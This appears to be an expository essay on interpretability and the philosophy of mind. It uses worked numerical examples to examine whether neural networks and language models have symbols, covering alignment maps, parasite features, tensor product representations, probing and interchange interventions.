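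Another experiment used Pythia, a family of language models. In a typical text, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. Of the models tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million connection strengths learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

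The largest model began to learn the task around step 3,000 of training. A non-linear map with eight layers was close to perfect throughout, even before training began, whereas linear maps came close only when training was complete. A near-perfect score for an untrained model isn't evidence that the model has a symbol for the order of names.

Sutter and colleagues describe the result as a dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network encodes in some other way, but if they allow all maps, the test is uninformative. The linear results seem more believable because they track the model's own performance, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formalize this intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

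A further experiment suggests a solution. A map trained on texts with one set of names did badly when tested on texts with other names. We would expect this if the map had memorised facts about particular names instead of finding a variable that the model uses for names in general.

### Linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that allowing only linear maps isn't enough. Its hypothetical example adds a unit to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1). The unit has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything the model does. The model also has a direction for grammatical number, and the next verb is made singular by a value below zero along that direction and plural by a value above zero.

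As a numerical example, we can write the two values as a pair, with gender first. "The man next to the counter" might give (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" (1, −0.5), so both lead to "is". Suppose a linear map treats the diagonal direction, halfway between gender and number, as a single coordinate. Copying this coordinate from the sentence about the woman into the sentence about the man adds 1 to both values, which gives (0, 0.5) and changes the verb to "are". The subject's gender then seems to control whether the verb is plural, although the gender unit does nothing.

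The researchers call this a parasite feature. It combines a direction that distinguishes between inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. They found one for gender and plural verbs in a real Pythia model, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. That feature was implausible, but they also found a much more plausible one in Llama-3.1-8B, for carrying in two-digit addition. The sum 27 + 64 requires carrying a one and 18 + 11 doesn't. If the model has a variable for carrying, moving its value from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. The learned maps usually produced changes of this kind.

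However, the model hardly seems to depend on this feature. It normally answered 99.1% of the sums correctly, and it still answered 98.8% correctly when the researchers removed the two dimensions they had found with the map. Removing two random dimensions gave an average of 99.12%. This is strong evidence but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The geometry also suggests that the model doesn't use the feature, since the direction that separated sums with and without carrying was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. In a comparison case, where the verb does depend on whether the subject is singular or plural, the corresponding directions could line up.

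Stricter limits on the maps may help in some cases. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), a network can align with an algorithm in more than one way. The paper's definition of a representation allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector, which would rule out parasite features that depend on stretching a small difference into a large one. But rotations don't lengthen vectors, so the definition still allows them, and Sutter and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper that even rotations can produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

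### Mappings that predict

Geiger and colleagues accept the 2025 theorem and are still willing to say that a network implements any algorithm that it matches under some map, since the map shows how one could control the network. But they don't think that all such claims explain very much. (They also suggest that the complicated maps are very hard to learn, but in the experiments this was true only of the algorithm that copies the first item.)

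They illustrate the point with a circuit for the task of comparing two pairs. One of its two inner units, D₁, is on when the first pair matches, and the other, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four items. Neither unit alone shows whether the second pair matches. But the second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ have the same value, so a reversible map can turn this circuit into one with a separate unit for each pair. By the minimal definition, the circuit therefore compares the second pair. However, to change only the result for the first pair, one has to fix D₁ and also rewire D₂ so that it depends on the second pair alone. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under matching interventions doesn't show where a system represents each variable.

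Geiger and colleagues think we are reluctant to describe the circuit this way because we usually want explanations that let us predict what a system will do in new cases. Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, the child should also be able to do the task with arrows instead of faces, as long as they can tell up from down. If they can't, we were wrong about how they do the task. Geiger and colleagues report a similar finding for language models by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate variables and found that this helped predict how the models handled new versions of a task. For example, a model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers might be given the price in Turkish lira.

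Testing the map on new inputs seems the right way to deal with the triviality result. A map that can look up every input used to fit it will fit those inputs whatever the network is like, but this gives it no particular advantage on new ones.

### Fifty symbols in six contexts

Suppose the network that plans trips has 50 symbols for conditions, such as calm weather or a closed marina, and that each can occur on 6 kinds of trip. If every combination is a separate type, there are 50 × 6 = 300 types. If the network instead combines 50 symbols with 6 modifiers, there are only 56. The smaller number isn't evidence by itself, because one can always write "calm + boat" as a name for one of 300 unrelated states. The claim has to say something about the states themselves. In the simplest version, the state for symbol s in context c is a sum,

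$$v_{s,c} = u_s + m_c,$$

where $u_s$ is a vector for the symbol and $m_c$ is a vector for the modifier. The following states have only two numbers each, to keep the arithmetic short:

| Condition | Car trip | Boat trip |
|---|---|---|
| Calm weather | (2, 1) | (2, 4) |
| Marina closed | (5, 1) | ? |

For calm weather, going from a car trip to a boat trip adds (0, 3). If the modifiers are the same for every symbol, the missing state must be (5, 1) + (0, 3) = (5, 4). A measurement of (9, 0) would disprove the claim.

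In the full table, 55 cells are enough to predict the rest. One could measure all 50 symbols on car trips and then measure calm weather on the 5 other kinds of trip. The first 50 measurements show how the symbols differ from one another, and the other 5 show how the modifiers differ. Together they predict the remaining 49 × 5 = 245 cells. If each state is a list of 1,000 numbers, this gives 245,000 predictions that could be wrong.

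The number is 55 rather than 56 because adding any fixed vector to all the symbols and subtracting it from all the modifiers leaves every sum unchanged. We therefore can't determine the vector for calm weather without a modifier from the table, unless we choose to treat one kind of trip as the unmodified case. The measured cells must also link every symbol and every context through shared rows and columns. Measuring 9 symbols on all 6 kinds of trip and a tenth symbol on one kind also takes 55 measurements, but provides no information about the other 40 symbols.

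The claim is a substantive one about form if it meets four conditions:

1. The investigator sorts the inputs by symbol and context without using the effect that the claim should explain, such as buying fuel.
2. The investigator chooses the allowed class of mappings in advance.
3. Each modifier is the same for all 50 symbols.
4. The claim predicts cases that the investigator didn't use to fit it.

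The second condition matters because an unrestricted map could move any 300 different states to the positions that the sums require. A reversible linear map can't do this, because if the four states in a rectangle of the table don't fit the sum before the map, they won't fit it afterwards. A map that throws away some dimensions could still remove the mismatch.

A real network won't fit the sums exactly, so one has to compare the errors with those of a simpler guess, such as that the kind of trip makes no difference. A poor fit wouldn't show that the network has no symbols, since it might combine them with modifiers in some way other than addition.

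Even if all 245 predictions are accurate, we still don't know what the modifiers do, because the formula doesn't specify what the states represent or how the network uses them. The sums could fit equally well whether the 6 contexts were languages, attitudes or times. If they were languages, the modifiers might change only the form, as when a French word replaces an English one with the same meaning. If they included belief, supposition and desire, the modifiers might change the attitude. If they were times, such as yesterday, today and tomorrow, the modifiers would change the content, since "calm yesterday" and "calm tomorrow" can differ in whether they are true.

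They could also fit if nothing modified the symbol, because $m_c$ might just be information about the trip alongside the symbol. Showing that $m_c$ is a contextual modifier would require evidence that it changes what the network does with the symbol for calm weather.

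## Symbols as bindings of fillers to roles in activation vectors

In the late 1980s the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky suggested finding the part of a network's state that represents coffee by subtracting the state for a cup without coffee from the state for a cup with coffee. Suppose each unit stands for a small feature of the scene. The cup with coffee turns on units for an upright container, a finger-sized handle, a hot liquid, a burnt smell, and a brown liquid touching porcelain. The empty cup turns on only the first two, so the subtraction leaves the hot liquid, the burnt smell, and the brown liquid touching porcelain.

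That remainder represents coffee as it appears in a cup. The same subtraction with a can of coffee might leave brown granules and a burnt smell, with no liquid or porcelain. The two remainders resemble each other, but neither represents coffee in every setting. Smolensky was happy with this because he thought mental states have constituents only approximately.

He was answering a challenge from Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that thought is *systematic*. For example, anyone who can think that cats chase dogs can also think that dogs chase cats. They thought only representations built from reusable parts could explain this, so a neural network would either lack such parts and leave systematicity unexplained, or have them and just be a way of building a language of thought.

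Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that the coffee in Smolensky's example is not a real constituent, for two reasons. A real constituent is present whenever the whole is, as the word "coffee" is present in every copy of the phrase "cup with coffee". It is also the same in every context, as Fodor required of syntax generally, but coffee in a cup and coffee in a can are different vectors.

### Binding by multiplication

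Smolensky also made a more exact proposal, the *tensor product representation*, which treats a structure as a set of *fillers*, each in a *role*. A role here is a position in a structure, such as numerator or subject, not a causal role. The fraction 3/7 has the filler 3 in the numerator role and the filler 7 in the denominator role.

Each filler and each role gets a vector. To keep the arithmetic easy, let 3 be (1, 0), 7 be (0, 1), numerator be (1, 0) and denominator be (0, 1). The next step is to combine each filler with its role by taking their *outer product*, a grid in which the entry in row i and column j is the filler's i-th number times the role's j-th number:

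$$3 \otimes \text{numerator} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 7 \otimes \text{denominator} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding the grids gives the representation of the whole fraction. For 3/7 this is the identity matrix, and for 7/3 it is the same matrix with its columns swapped:

$$3/7 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 7/3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

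Multiplying the matrix by the numerator vector, an operation called *unbinding*, gives the vector for the number in the numerator. For 3/7, the first row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the second gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), the vector for 3. For 7/3, the same multiplication gives (0, 1), the vector for 7.

The role vectors don't have to be perpendicular. If the denominator vector were (0.6, 0.8), multiplying by the numerator vector would give (1, 0.6), which is a 3 with some 7 mixed in. But multiplying by (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to this denominator vector, gives exactly (1, 0) again. A vector like this exists for every role as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

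The multiplication in the outer product matters. The formula in the previous section added a vector for the symbol to a vector for its context. Doing that here would give 3 + numerator + 7 + denominator = (2, 2) for both fractions. Adding a separate vector for each combination, such as 3-as-numerator or 3-as-denominator, would distinguish the fractions, but the two vectors for 3 need not have anything in common. With outer products, the same vector for 3 goes into both fractions, so the proposal answers the complaint that constituents vary with context.

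### Whether a recoverable constituent is a real one

It is less clear that the constituents are present. In the example, the vector for 3 is visible as the first column of the matrix for 3/7, but that is only because the role vectors are so simple. Suppose numerator is (0.6, 0.8) and denominator is (0.8, −0.6). The matrix for 3/7 is then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

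Multiplying by the numerator vector still gives (1, 0), but (1, 0) is no longer a row or a column.

Fodor and McLaughlin stipulated that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), thinks that their main worry was about causes. Their argument against tensor products is roughly:

1. A process can respond to a constituent only if a token of the constituent is there to have effects.
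2. The matrix for 3/7 contains no token of 3, although one can compute the vector for 3 from it.
3. Therefore, no process can respond to the constituents of 3/7.

They also accused Smolensky of confusing having constituents with representing them. A cake recipe, for example, represents eggs as part of the cake without containing any.

Aydede replies that a language of thought, as Fodor and Pylyshyn defined it, requires only that meaningful parts combine into larger representations and that mental operations respond to this structure. Neither condition requires the parts to be side by side like letters in a word. Aydede concludes that any system that meets both conditions has a language of thought, and that how it stores the parts is a matter of implementation. This counts against Fodor and McLaughlin, but also against connectionists such as Tim van Gelder, who thought that networks with hidden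 constituents would be an alternative to the language of thought.

Aydede leaves open whether a network can meet the second condition without explicit constituents. He points out that Fodor and McLaughlin gave no argument that it can't, beyond asking how else it could work. David Chalmers claimed to have built a network that does.

A single unit shows that premise 1 is too strong. If the unit's weights are 3 ⊗ numerator, which has (0.6, 0.8) in the first row and zeros in the second, its input for 3/7 is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. The matrix for 7/3 has (0.8, −0.6) as its first row, so the input is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The unit is on when 3 is the numerator and off when 3 is the denominator, although no part of the network ever produces the vector (1, 0). Fodor and McLaughlin could object that the unit only responds to four numbers, and that the 3 is in our description of them, but one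 could equally say that a computer only responds to voltages.

A more serious problem is that a matrix has more than one set of possible constituents. The identity matrix is 3/7 with our original vectors, but it is also

$$(0.6, 0.8) \otimes (0.6, 0.8) \;+\; (0.8, -0.6) \otimes (0.8, -0.6),$$

which has two different fillers in two different roles. Nothing in the four numbers favours one reading. If 3 and 7 are the real constituents, that must be because of how the network produces and uses the matrix. For instance, taking out the contribution of 3 and putting in that of 8 should make the network act as if the fraction were 8/7. So being able to recover a constituent isn't enough. One can recover the words of an encrypted letter too, but a program that copies the file doesn't respond to them.

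### Fitting the formula to trained networks

Smolensky proposed tensor products as a design for networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks end up with something similar through training. (Smolensky is one of the colleagues.) They approximate a network's state h with

$$h \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b,$$

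where each f is a filler vector and each r is a role vector. W is a fixed linear map that turns the grid into a vector of the right length, and b is a fixed vector.

The researchers first decide which fillers and roles each input contains. Training then finds the vectors, W, and b that minimize the average squared error between the formula's output and the network's real states. Finally, the researchers replace the network's state with the formula's output and let the rest of the network run. The score is the proportion of new inputs for which the network's whole output is still correct.

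Their simplest networks copied lists of one to six letters, reversed them, or interleaved letters from the two ends, so that QMZVR became QRMVZ. They used four architectures, including transformers, and trained ten copies of each for every task. For each network they compared five ways of assigning roles, which the following table illustrates with the list QMZC:

| Role scheme | Role of M | Number of roles |
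|---|---|---|
| Left to right | second | 6 |
| Right to left | third from last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | second and third from last | 21 |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | 1 |

With bidirectional roles, average accuracy after the replacement was 97.3% for one combination of architecture and task and over 99% for the other eleven. A bag of words, which ignores order, did badly throughout. In the recurrent networks that reversed lists, counting from the right worked almost as well as bidirectional roles, and counting from the left worked much worse, which makes sense for that task.

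The neighbour scheme has 729 roles, which give it more numbers to adjust, but it lost to bidirectional roles in every case. Extra flexibility alone therefore doesn't make a scheme win. The researchers also trained networks to put letters in alphabetical order, a task where the original order doesn't matter. A bag of words did reasonably well on these networks, so the method doesn't detect order in every network.

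The method can still attribute more structure to a network than it has. Bidirectional roles contain all the information in left-to-right roles, so they would fit a network that only counts positions from the left. McCoy and colleagues accept this because they wanted to know whether some tensor product fits, not which one. The most common rival schemes for binding vectors are special cases of their formula, so a good fit doesn't rule those out either.

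### Language models

In a language model, it is less obvious which vector represents a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues started with the full stop, assuming that it gathers information about the sentence before it. For each of five layers in seven open language models, they trained an additional network to reconstruct the text from the full stop's vector. With simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", these networks reconstructed the text perfectly from both the real vectors and the fitted ones.

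With more complicated sentences, the fitted vectors often worked better than the real ones. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the additional network reconstructed 71% of sentences from the real vectors and 96% from the fitted ones, although it was trained only on real ones. McCoy and colleagues think that the real vectors are noisy versions of a tensor product, and that the formula removes the noise. This is plausible, but the fitted vectors also have an unfair advantage because the formula builds them from the correct list of words and positions. If an adjective is missing from the real vector, the fitted one still includes it. The result shows that the additional network learned to rely on tensor product structure, but it is weaker evidence about how much of each sentence the real vectors preserve.

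These experiments also don't show that the language model itself uses the structure, because another network read the vectors. The researchers therefore ran a more demanding test on GPT-OSS-20b, using six tasks: arithmetic such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting English sentences (into the passive, into the present tense, and as a question). At every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the first token that varied between inputs and for every token after it, then let the model answer.

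In the best role scheme, each token's vector contains that token and all the earlier ones, and each role combines two positions. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector at "poet" contains *spy* in the role "subject noun, as represented at the object noun". With this scheme, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task. Schemes where each vector contained only its own token did worse, so the vectors seem to hold information about several words.

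The role schemes are harder to compare here than for the letter networks, because the best scheme had more roles in five of the six tasks than the next-best scheme, which used only word order. In the syllogism task it fit better with fewer roles (1,772 against 1,956), so flexibility can't fully explain its better fit. The researchers also wrote the roles using their own knowledge of each task. In arithmetic, for example, a role records whether a number is negative and which operators have come before it. A good fit therefore shows that the model's states vary systematically with this analysis of the input, but not how the model arrives at the analysis.

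Unlike the unrestricted maps that can match any network to any algorithm, the formula can fail to fit a network, because it requires specific relationships between the network's states. With left-to-right roles, for example, the state for QMZ minus the state for QS plus the state for VS must equal the state for VMZ.

### Changing one filler or one role

If a state is a sum of bindings, it should be possible to replace one binding with another. To change QMZ into QMU, McCoy and colleagues subtracted the fitted vector for Z in third place from the network's real state and added the one for U in third place. The letter networks then behaved almost exactly as if the list had been QMU. This replacement usually changes every number in the state, so it doesn't require the third letter to have its own units.

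They tried 31 kinds of change in GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each, and the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. For example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and changes of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. They could also keep a filler and change its role. Moving *polite* from the object to the subject made the model treat "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as "The polite economists stopped the tourists". When the task was to put a sentence into the present tense, moving an adjective worked 98% of the time and moving a prepositional phrase worked 89% of the time.

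Editing only a word's own vectors was nearly enough to change a filler, but much less effective for changing a role. So the word's identity seems to be recorded mostly at the word itself, while information about its position in the structure is spread over later tokens.

"Role" could still just mean the word's place in the line. To check this, the researchers compared these two changes:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
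- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

Both edits move *popular* from fifth to eighth place, but the grammatical positions differ. If only the word's place in the sequence mattered, the edit for one sentence should work on the other. In sentences with prepositional phrases like these, the edit with the right grammatical positions worked at least 94% of the time, and the one with the wrong positions at most 7%. With relative clauses, such as "who the professor stops", the wrong edit worked up to 61% of the time, so place in the sequence probably matters there as well as grammatical position.

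McCoy and colleagues take the 90.3% average as a sign that the model has symbols only approximately, a view Smolensky has held since the 1980s. The score might also mean that they chose slightly wrong roles or that the fitted vectors are imprecise. Even a perfect symbol system would fail some of these tests if the investigator misdescribed its grammar.

### Combinations the fit never saw

The results so far are compatible with a network that has a separate vector for every combination, such as Q-in-first-place. The formula can fit such a network if its filler and role vectors have enough dimensions. If every letter and every position has its own dimension, each outer product has a single 1 in its own cell of the grid, and W can map each cell to any vector, which makes the formula a lookup table.

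To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some combinations when fitting the formula. In the letter experiments, the fitting data might leave out A in first place, C in third and D in fourth, but include these letters in other places. They then tested the formula on lists such as AMCDQW. If the network had unrelated vectors for each combination, one could at best place M, Q and W correctly and guess the order of A, C and D. The guess would be right one time in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and in general one time in n! for n withheld combinations.

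They checked the method on two networks whose structure they knew. One encoded lists with a tensor product, and the other had a separate random vector for every combination of letter and position. Both learned to copy lists with over 99% accuracy, and the formula worked well for both when it was fitted to every combination. On withheld combinations, it still worked for the first network but failed completely for the second. This control shows that preserving a network's behaviour isn't enough to show that the network reuses its symbols.

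Among the trained networks, the formula clearly beat the guessing rate for all the letter networks except the standard transformers that interleaved lists, and for the middle layers of all seven language models. At the first layer of some language models, it did no better than guessing. In GPT-OSS, it succeeded on five of the six tasks and failed on arithmetic.

The researchers had to penalise the formula for using too many dimensions, and sometimes this greatly improved accuracy. In one comparison on three language models, accuracy with five withheld combinations was 0% without the penalty and 86% to 90% with it, which shows how easily the formula turns into a lookup table. The test is still fair, because the researchers chose the penalty's strength using different withheld combinations from those in the final test.

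The networks themselves had been trained on the withheld combinations, so the test doesn't show that they could have handled new ones. Networks often fail on new combinations. In earlier work by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, a network trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when the word was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop shared structure only for the combinations in their training data. If so, the result only partly answers Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted an explanation of why anyone who can think one thought can also think its rearrangements.

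### Four other methods

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, claim that tensor products also explain why several popular ways of studying networks work. They fitted the formula to recurrent networks that handle lists of six numbers, and to six language and embedding models reading sentences such as "the linguist will see the student". (An embedding model turns a text into a single vector.) They then used the fit to imitate four methods:

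- *Additive analogies* combine states by addition and subtraction. For example, the state for 2 1 7 minus that for 3 1 0 plus that for 3 5 0 is close to the state for 2 5 7. On the formula, everything cancels except the difference between 5 and 1 in second place. Predicting this difference from the fit worked at least as well as calculating it from real states.
- *Linear probes* are simple classifiers that read a property off a state. Unbinding is also a linear calculation, so Zhang and McCoy could write down a probe for each position without training it. These probes largely matched trained ones, and often did badly at the same positions. For the first number in one reversing network, the trained probe was right 58.7% of the time and the constructed one 57.3%.
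- *Sparse autoencoders* rewrite a state as a sum of a few features from a long list. Zhang and McCoy constructed one with a feature for each combination of word and position. It reconstructed the states a little less accurately than trained ones did, but its features picked out the intended combinations well.
- *Activation patching* is a kind of interchange intervention. Instead of taking a state from a second run, Zhang and McCoy calculated it from the first by changing the subject according to the fit. The effects were almost identical, with a correlation above 0.999 in all three language models.

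Deriving these results from one fit is impressive, but most of them would follow equally well if each combination had its own vector. In the analogy, for instance, subtracting the vector for 1-in-second-place from the vector for 5-in-second-place gives the same result whether or not 5-in-second-place has anything in common with 5-in-third-place. Zhang and McCoy take the success of the constructed probes as a sign that different positions share filler vectors. But for the number lists, their filler and role vectors had 64 dimensions each, more than there were numbers or positions, so the formula could have given each combination an unrelated vector. Their evidence against that is an exploratory experiment in which the fit worked on withheld combinations. The texts also all had a fixed structure, so we don't yet know whether the explanation covers these methods in ordinary use.

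### Fractions and football scores

When the formula predicts withheld combinations and the edits work, that is good evidence about form. It suggests that the model uses one symbol type for *spy* as subject and as object. The different effects of "The spy helped the poet" and "The poet helped the spy" then come from how the symbols are arranged, and we don't need two *spy* symbols to explain them. A role in a tensor product has its own vector, unlike position in the numeral 505, so we can change the role's vector while keeping the filler.

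This identifies types only within one model. A change in W can compensate for a rotation of all the filler vectors, so the fit doesn't give *spy* a unique vector to look for in another model. The same difficulty arises when comparing two training runs of one network.

The fit doesn't assign content to the symbols. Suppose an engineer trains one network to convert fractions such as 3/7 into decimals, and another to name the winner of football matches from scores such as 3–7. Both could use the same matrices, with one vector serving as *numerator* in the first network and *home team* in the second. The formula would fit both equally well. The labels come from the researchers, who know what the texts are about. Depending on one's theory of content, a difference in content between the two networks would have to come from what they do with the matrices or from how the matrices are connected to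 fractions and football matches.

The fit also can't show that two states have the same content. "The spy helped the poet" and "The poet was helped by the spy" report the same event. With roles based on word order, the formula gives them different vectors whether the model treats them as reports of one event or of two, and it could fit equally well in either case. Telling these cases apart requires checking what the model does with each sentence, such as whether it gives the same answer when asked who received help.

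## Intervention tests for what a component represents

The same matrices could represent fractions in one network and football scores in another, so knowing how a network arranges its symbols isn't enough to tell us what they represent. For more evidence, an investigator can check what information a component carries, or change the component and see whether the output changes in the way we would expect if it represented the proposed content.

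### Information that the network may not use

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates probing with a model that translates between English and French. An investigator records the first layer's activations for many texts and trains a *probe*, a simple classifier, to identify each text's language from its activations. If the probe does well, the layer carries information about the language, meaning that knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the language.

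*Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that a probe's score depends on the probing classifier and its training data, as well as on the network. A large probe may extract something that the network's own later layers could not. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt. If a clever person can follow the clues, an average adult may not be able to, but if a child can follow them, the adult surely can. This is why most probes are small and linear. However, a small probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is missing, since the network's later layers may be able to extract what the probe cannot.

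Probes can also detect the wrong property. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the activations of the language model LLaMA to separate true statements from false ones. The probes did well on the original kinds of statement, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions, sometimes to below chance. The probes had presumably detected a property that correlated with truth in the original statements.

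The choice of property can determine whether a linear probe works, as it did for Othello-GPT, a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. The first researchers to study it labelled each square black, white or empty, and only non-linear probes worked. When Nanda and colleagues labelled the squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, a linear probe worked. Both sets of labels describe the same board if you know whose turn it is.

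Even a perfect probe for the right property doesn't show whether the network uses the information. The gender unit described earlier would be easy to read, but it would affect nothing because it has no outgoing connections. In Othello-GPT, Nanda and colleagues added a vector that should turn one of "your" squares into one of "mine", and the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. So the model uses this information. But late in a game it often computes its next move before it computes the board, probably because almost every empty square is a legal move by then. We would learn little about how the model chose that move from a probe that read the board correctly at that stage.

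### An interchange intervention step by step

An interchange intervention tests whether a network uses part of its internal state. It replaces that part, as computed on one input, with the same part computed on another. Suppose a small network does the pair-comparison task from earlier, with letters as the items. It answers "yes" to AABB, where both pairs match, and to ABCD, where neither does, but "no" to AABC, where only the first pair does.

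First, the investigator chooses a causal model, which is a set of named variables with a rule for computing each one. Here M₁ is +1 if the first pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, M₂ is defined the same way for the second pair, and the answer is "yes" when M₁ and M₂ are equal.

The network has two inner units. We can suppose, though the investigator doesn't know it, that their state is

$$h = M_1\,(0.6,\,0.8) + M_2\,(0.8,\,-0.6).$$

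The output layer takes a reading along each of these two directions and answers "yes" if the readings have the same sign.

Next, the investigator picks a base input, AABC, and a source input, DEFF, and uses the causal model to predict the effect of the swap before intervening on the network. M₁ is +1 and M₂ is −1 on the base, and M₁ is −1 on the source. Replacing the base's M₁ with the source's makes both variables −1, so the answer should change from "no" to "yes".

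The investigator then has to guess which part of the network carries M₁. The table shows the results for two guesses, unit 2 and the reading along (0.6, 0.8).

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AABC | −0.2 | 1.4 | 1 | −1 | no |
| Source, DEFF | 0.2 | −1.4 | −1 | 1 | no |
| Base with unit 2 from the source | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.24 | 0.68 | no |
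| Base with reading 1 from the source | −1.4 | −0.2 | −1 | −1 | yes |

Swapping the reading gives the predicted answer and leaves the network in exactly the state that ABCD would produce. Swapping unit 2 doesn't give the predicted answer, but this is harder to interpret because no input produces the resulting state.

One swap is weak evidence, so the investigator repeats the test with other inputs and calculates the interchange intervention accuracy. This example has four kinds of base and four kinds of source, which makes 16 combinations. Tested as the carrier of M₁, unit 1 scores 4 out of 16, unit 2 scores 12, and the reading scores 16. Changing nothing would score 8, because the source and the base have the same value of M₁ in half of the combinations, so unit 2 is only 4 above that baseline. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable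 means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network as in the causal model.

### Learning what to swap

In a network with thousands of units, nobody can guess the right direction. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search*, which finds that direction by training an alignment map, in this case a rotation of the activation space. After each swap, the method adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the difference between the network's output and the causal model's prediction, then repeats the process. The network's own connections never change. In our example the rotation has only one angle, and the search should end with a coordinate that lies along (0.6, 0.8).

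The investigator also has to decide how many coordinates a variable needs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version of the method that also learns this number, and applies it to the language model Alpaca. The coordinates that belong to no variable go into a leftover subspace. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this subspace as holding activity irrelevant to the network's function.

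In the 2023 experiments, Geiger and colleagues trained a network to compare two pairs until it made no mistakes. Using distributed alignment search, they located the causal model's variables in the network with 100% accuracy. They also trained a language model to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". They again found a perfect match, with a causal model that has one yes-or-no variable for whether the first word entails the second.

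The two perfect scores had different explanations. On closer analysis, the part of the language model's state that the researchers had matched with entailment broke down into separate representations of the two words. Swapping that part had moved both representations together, so later layers could still compute how the words were related. The match variables in the other network did not break down this way. They encoded that two items were the same without encoding what the items were.

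An interpretation of a component can get a perfect score and still be wrong about what the component represents. For example, the interpretations "these two words stand in the entailment relation" and "the words are *dog* and *mammal*" predict the same answers for every swap of the whole component, and only swaps of its parts can distinguish them. As with other trained maps, the score should also be measured on new inputs.

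### Content inherited from a causal model

Suppose an investigator has found a good match and tested it properly. Geiger and colleagues (2025) propose that the component then inherits the content of the variable it realises. They assume that the inputs and outputs already have contents. In our example, the inputs represent letters and the output represents an answer about them. M₂ depends on the last two letters, and the answer depends on M₂, so M₂ represents whether the last two letters match. The direction (0.8, −0.6) plays the same part in the network, so it has the same content.

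This proposal is related to conceptual-role semantics, but Geiger and colleagues don't claim that role is all there is to content. They acknowledge that their proposal leaves open the large question of how the inputs and outputs got their contents.

On this account the vehicle can be rather abstract, such as a direction or a set of points in activation space. For some circuits no set of points works, so Geiger and colleagues identify the vehicle with an operation that puts the circuit into the relevant condition. That stretches the idea of a vehicle a long way, because a vehicle is supposed to have effects inside the system, whereas an operation is something an investigator does to it.

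If content comes from role in a causal model, there seems to be less room for differences in form:

1. A component has the content of the variable that it realises.
2. Any difference in role between two variables in the causal model makes a difference in their content.
3. Therefore, if two components have the same content but different causal roles, the difference must lie in details that the causal model leaves out.

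Premise 2 is stronger than anything Geiger and colleagues need. A causal model could contain two copies of M₁, one leading to the answer and the other to a separate report on the first pair. The copies have different roles, but they depend on the same letters in the same way, and it is natural to say that both represent whether the first pair matches. Someone who accepts this can find a difference in role without a difference in content inside the causal model. But someone who determines content by role alone has in effect accepted premise 2, and has to look for such a difference at a finer grain than the causal model.

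### What a finer grain can show

Suppose a larger network produces slightly different states for AA and BB, and both count as M₁ = +1. If moving the state for AA into a run on BB never changes the answer, then for this task the two states have the same content and differ in form. Now suppose the network also has to name the matching letter, and it outputs "A" after the swap. A finer causal model would need a variable for the letter, and in that model the two states differ in content. Both states represent a match but differ in which letter they represent, so the classification depends on the level of description.

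This may seem to undermine the distinction between form and content. For any difference between two states, one can write a more detailed causal model that includes it, and premise 2 then classifies it as a difference in content. In the most detailed model, no differences in form would remain.

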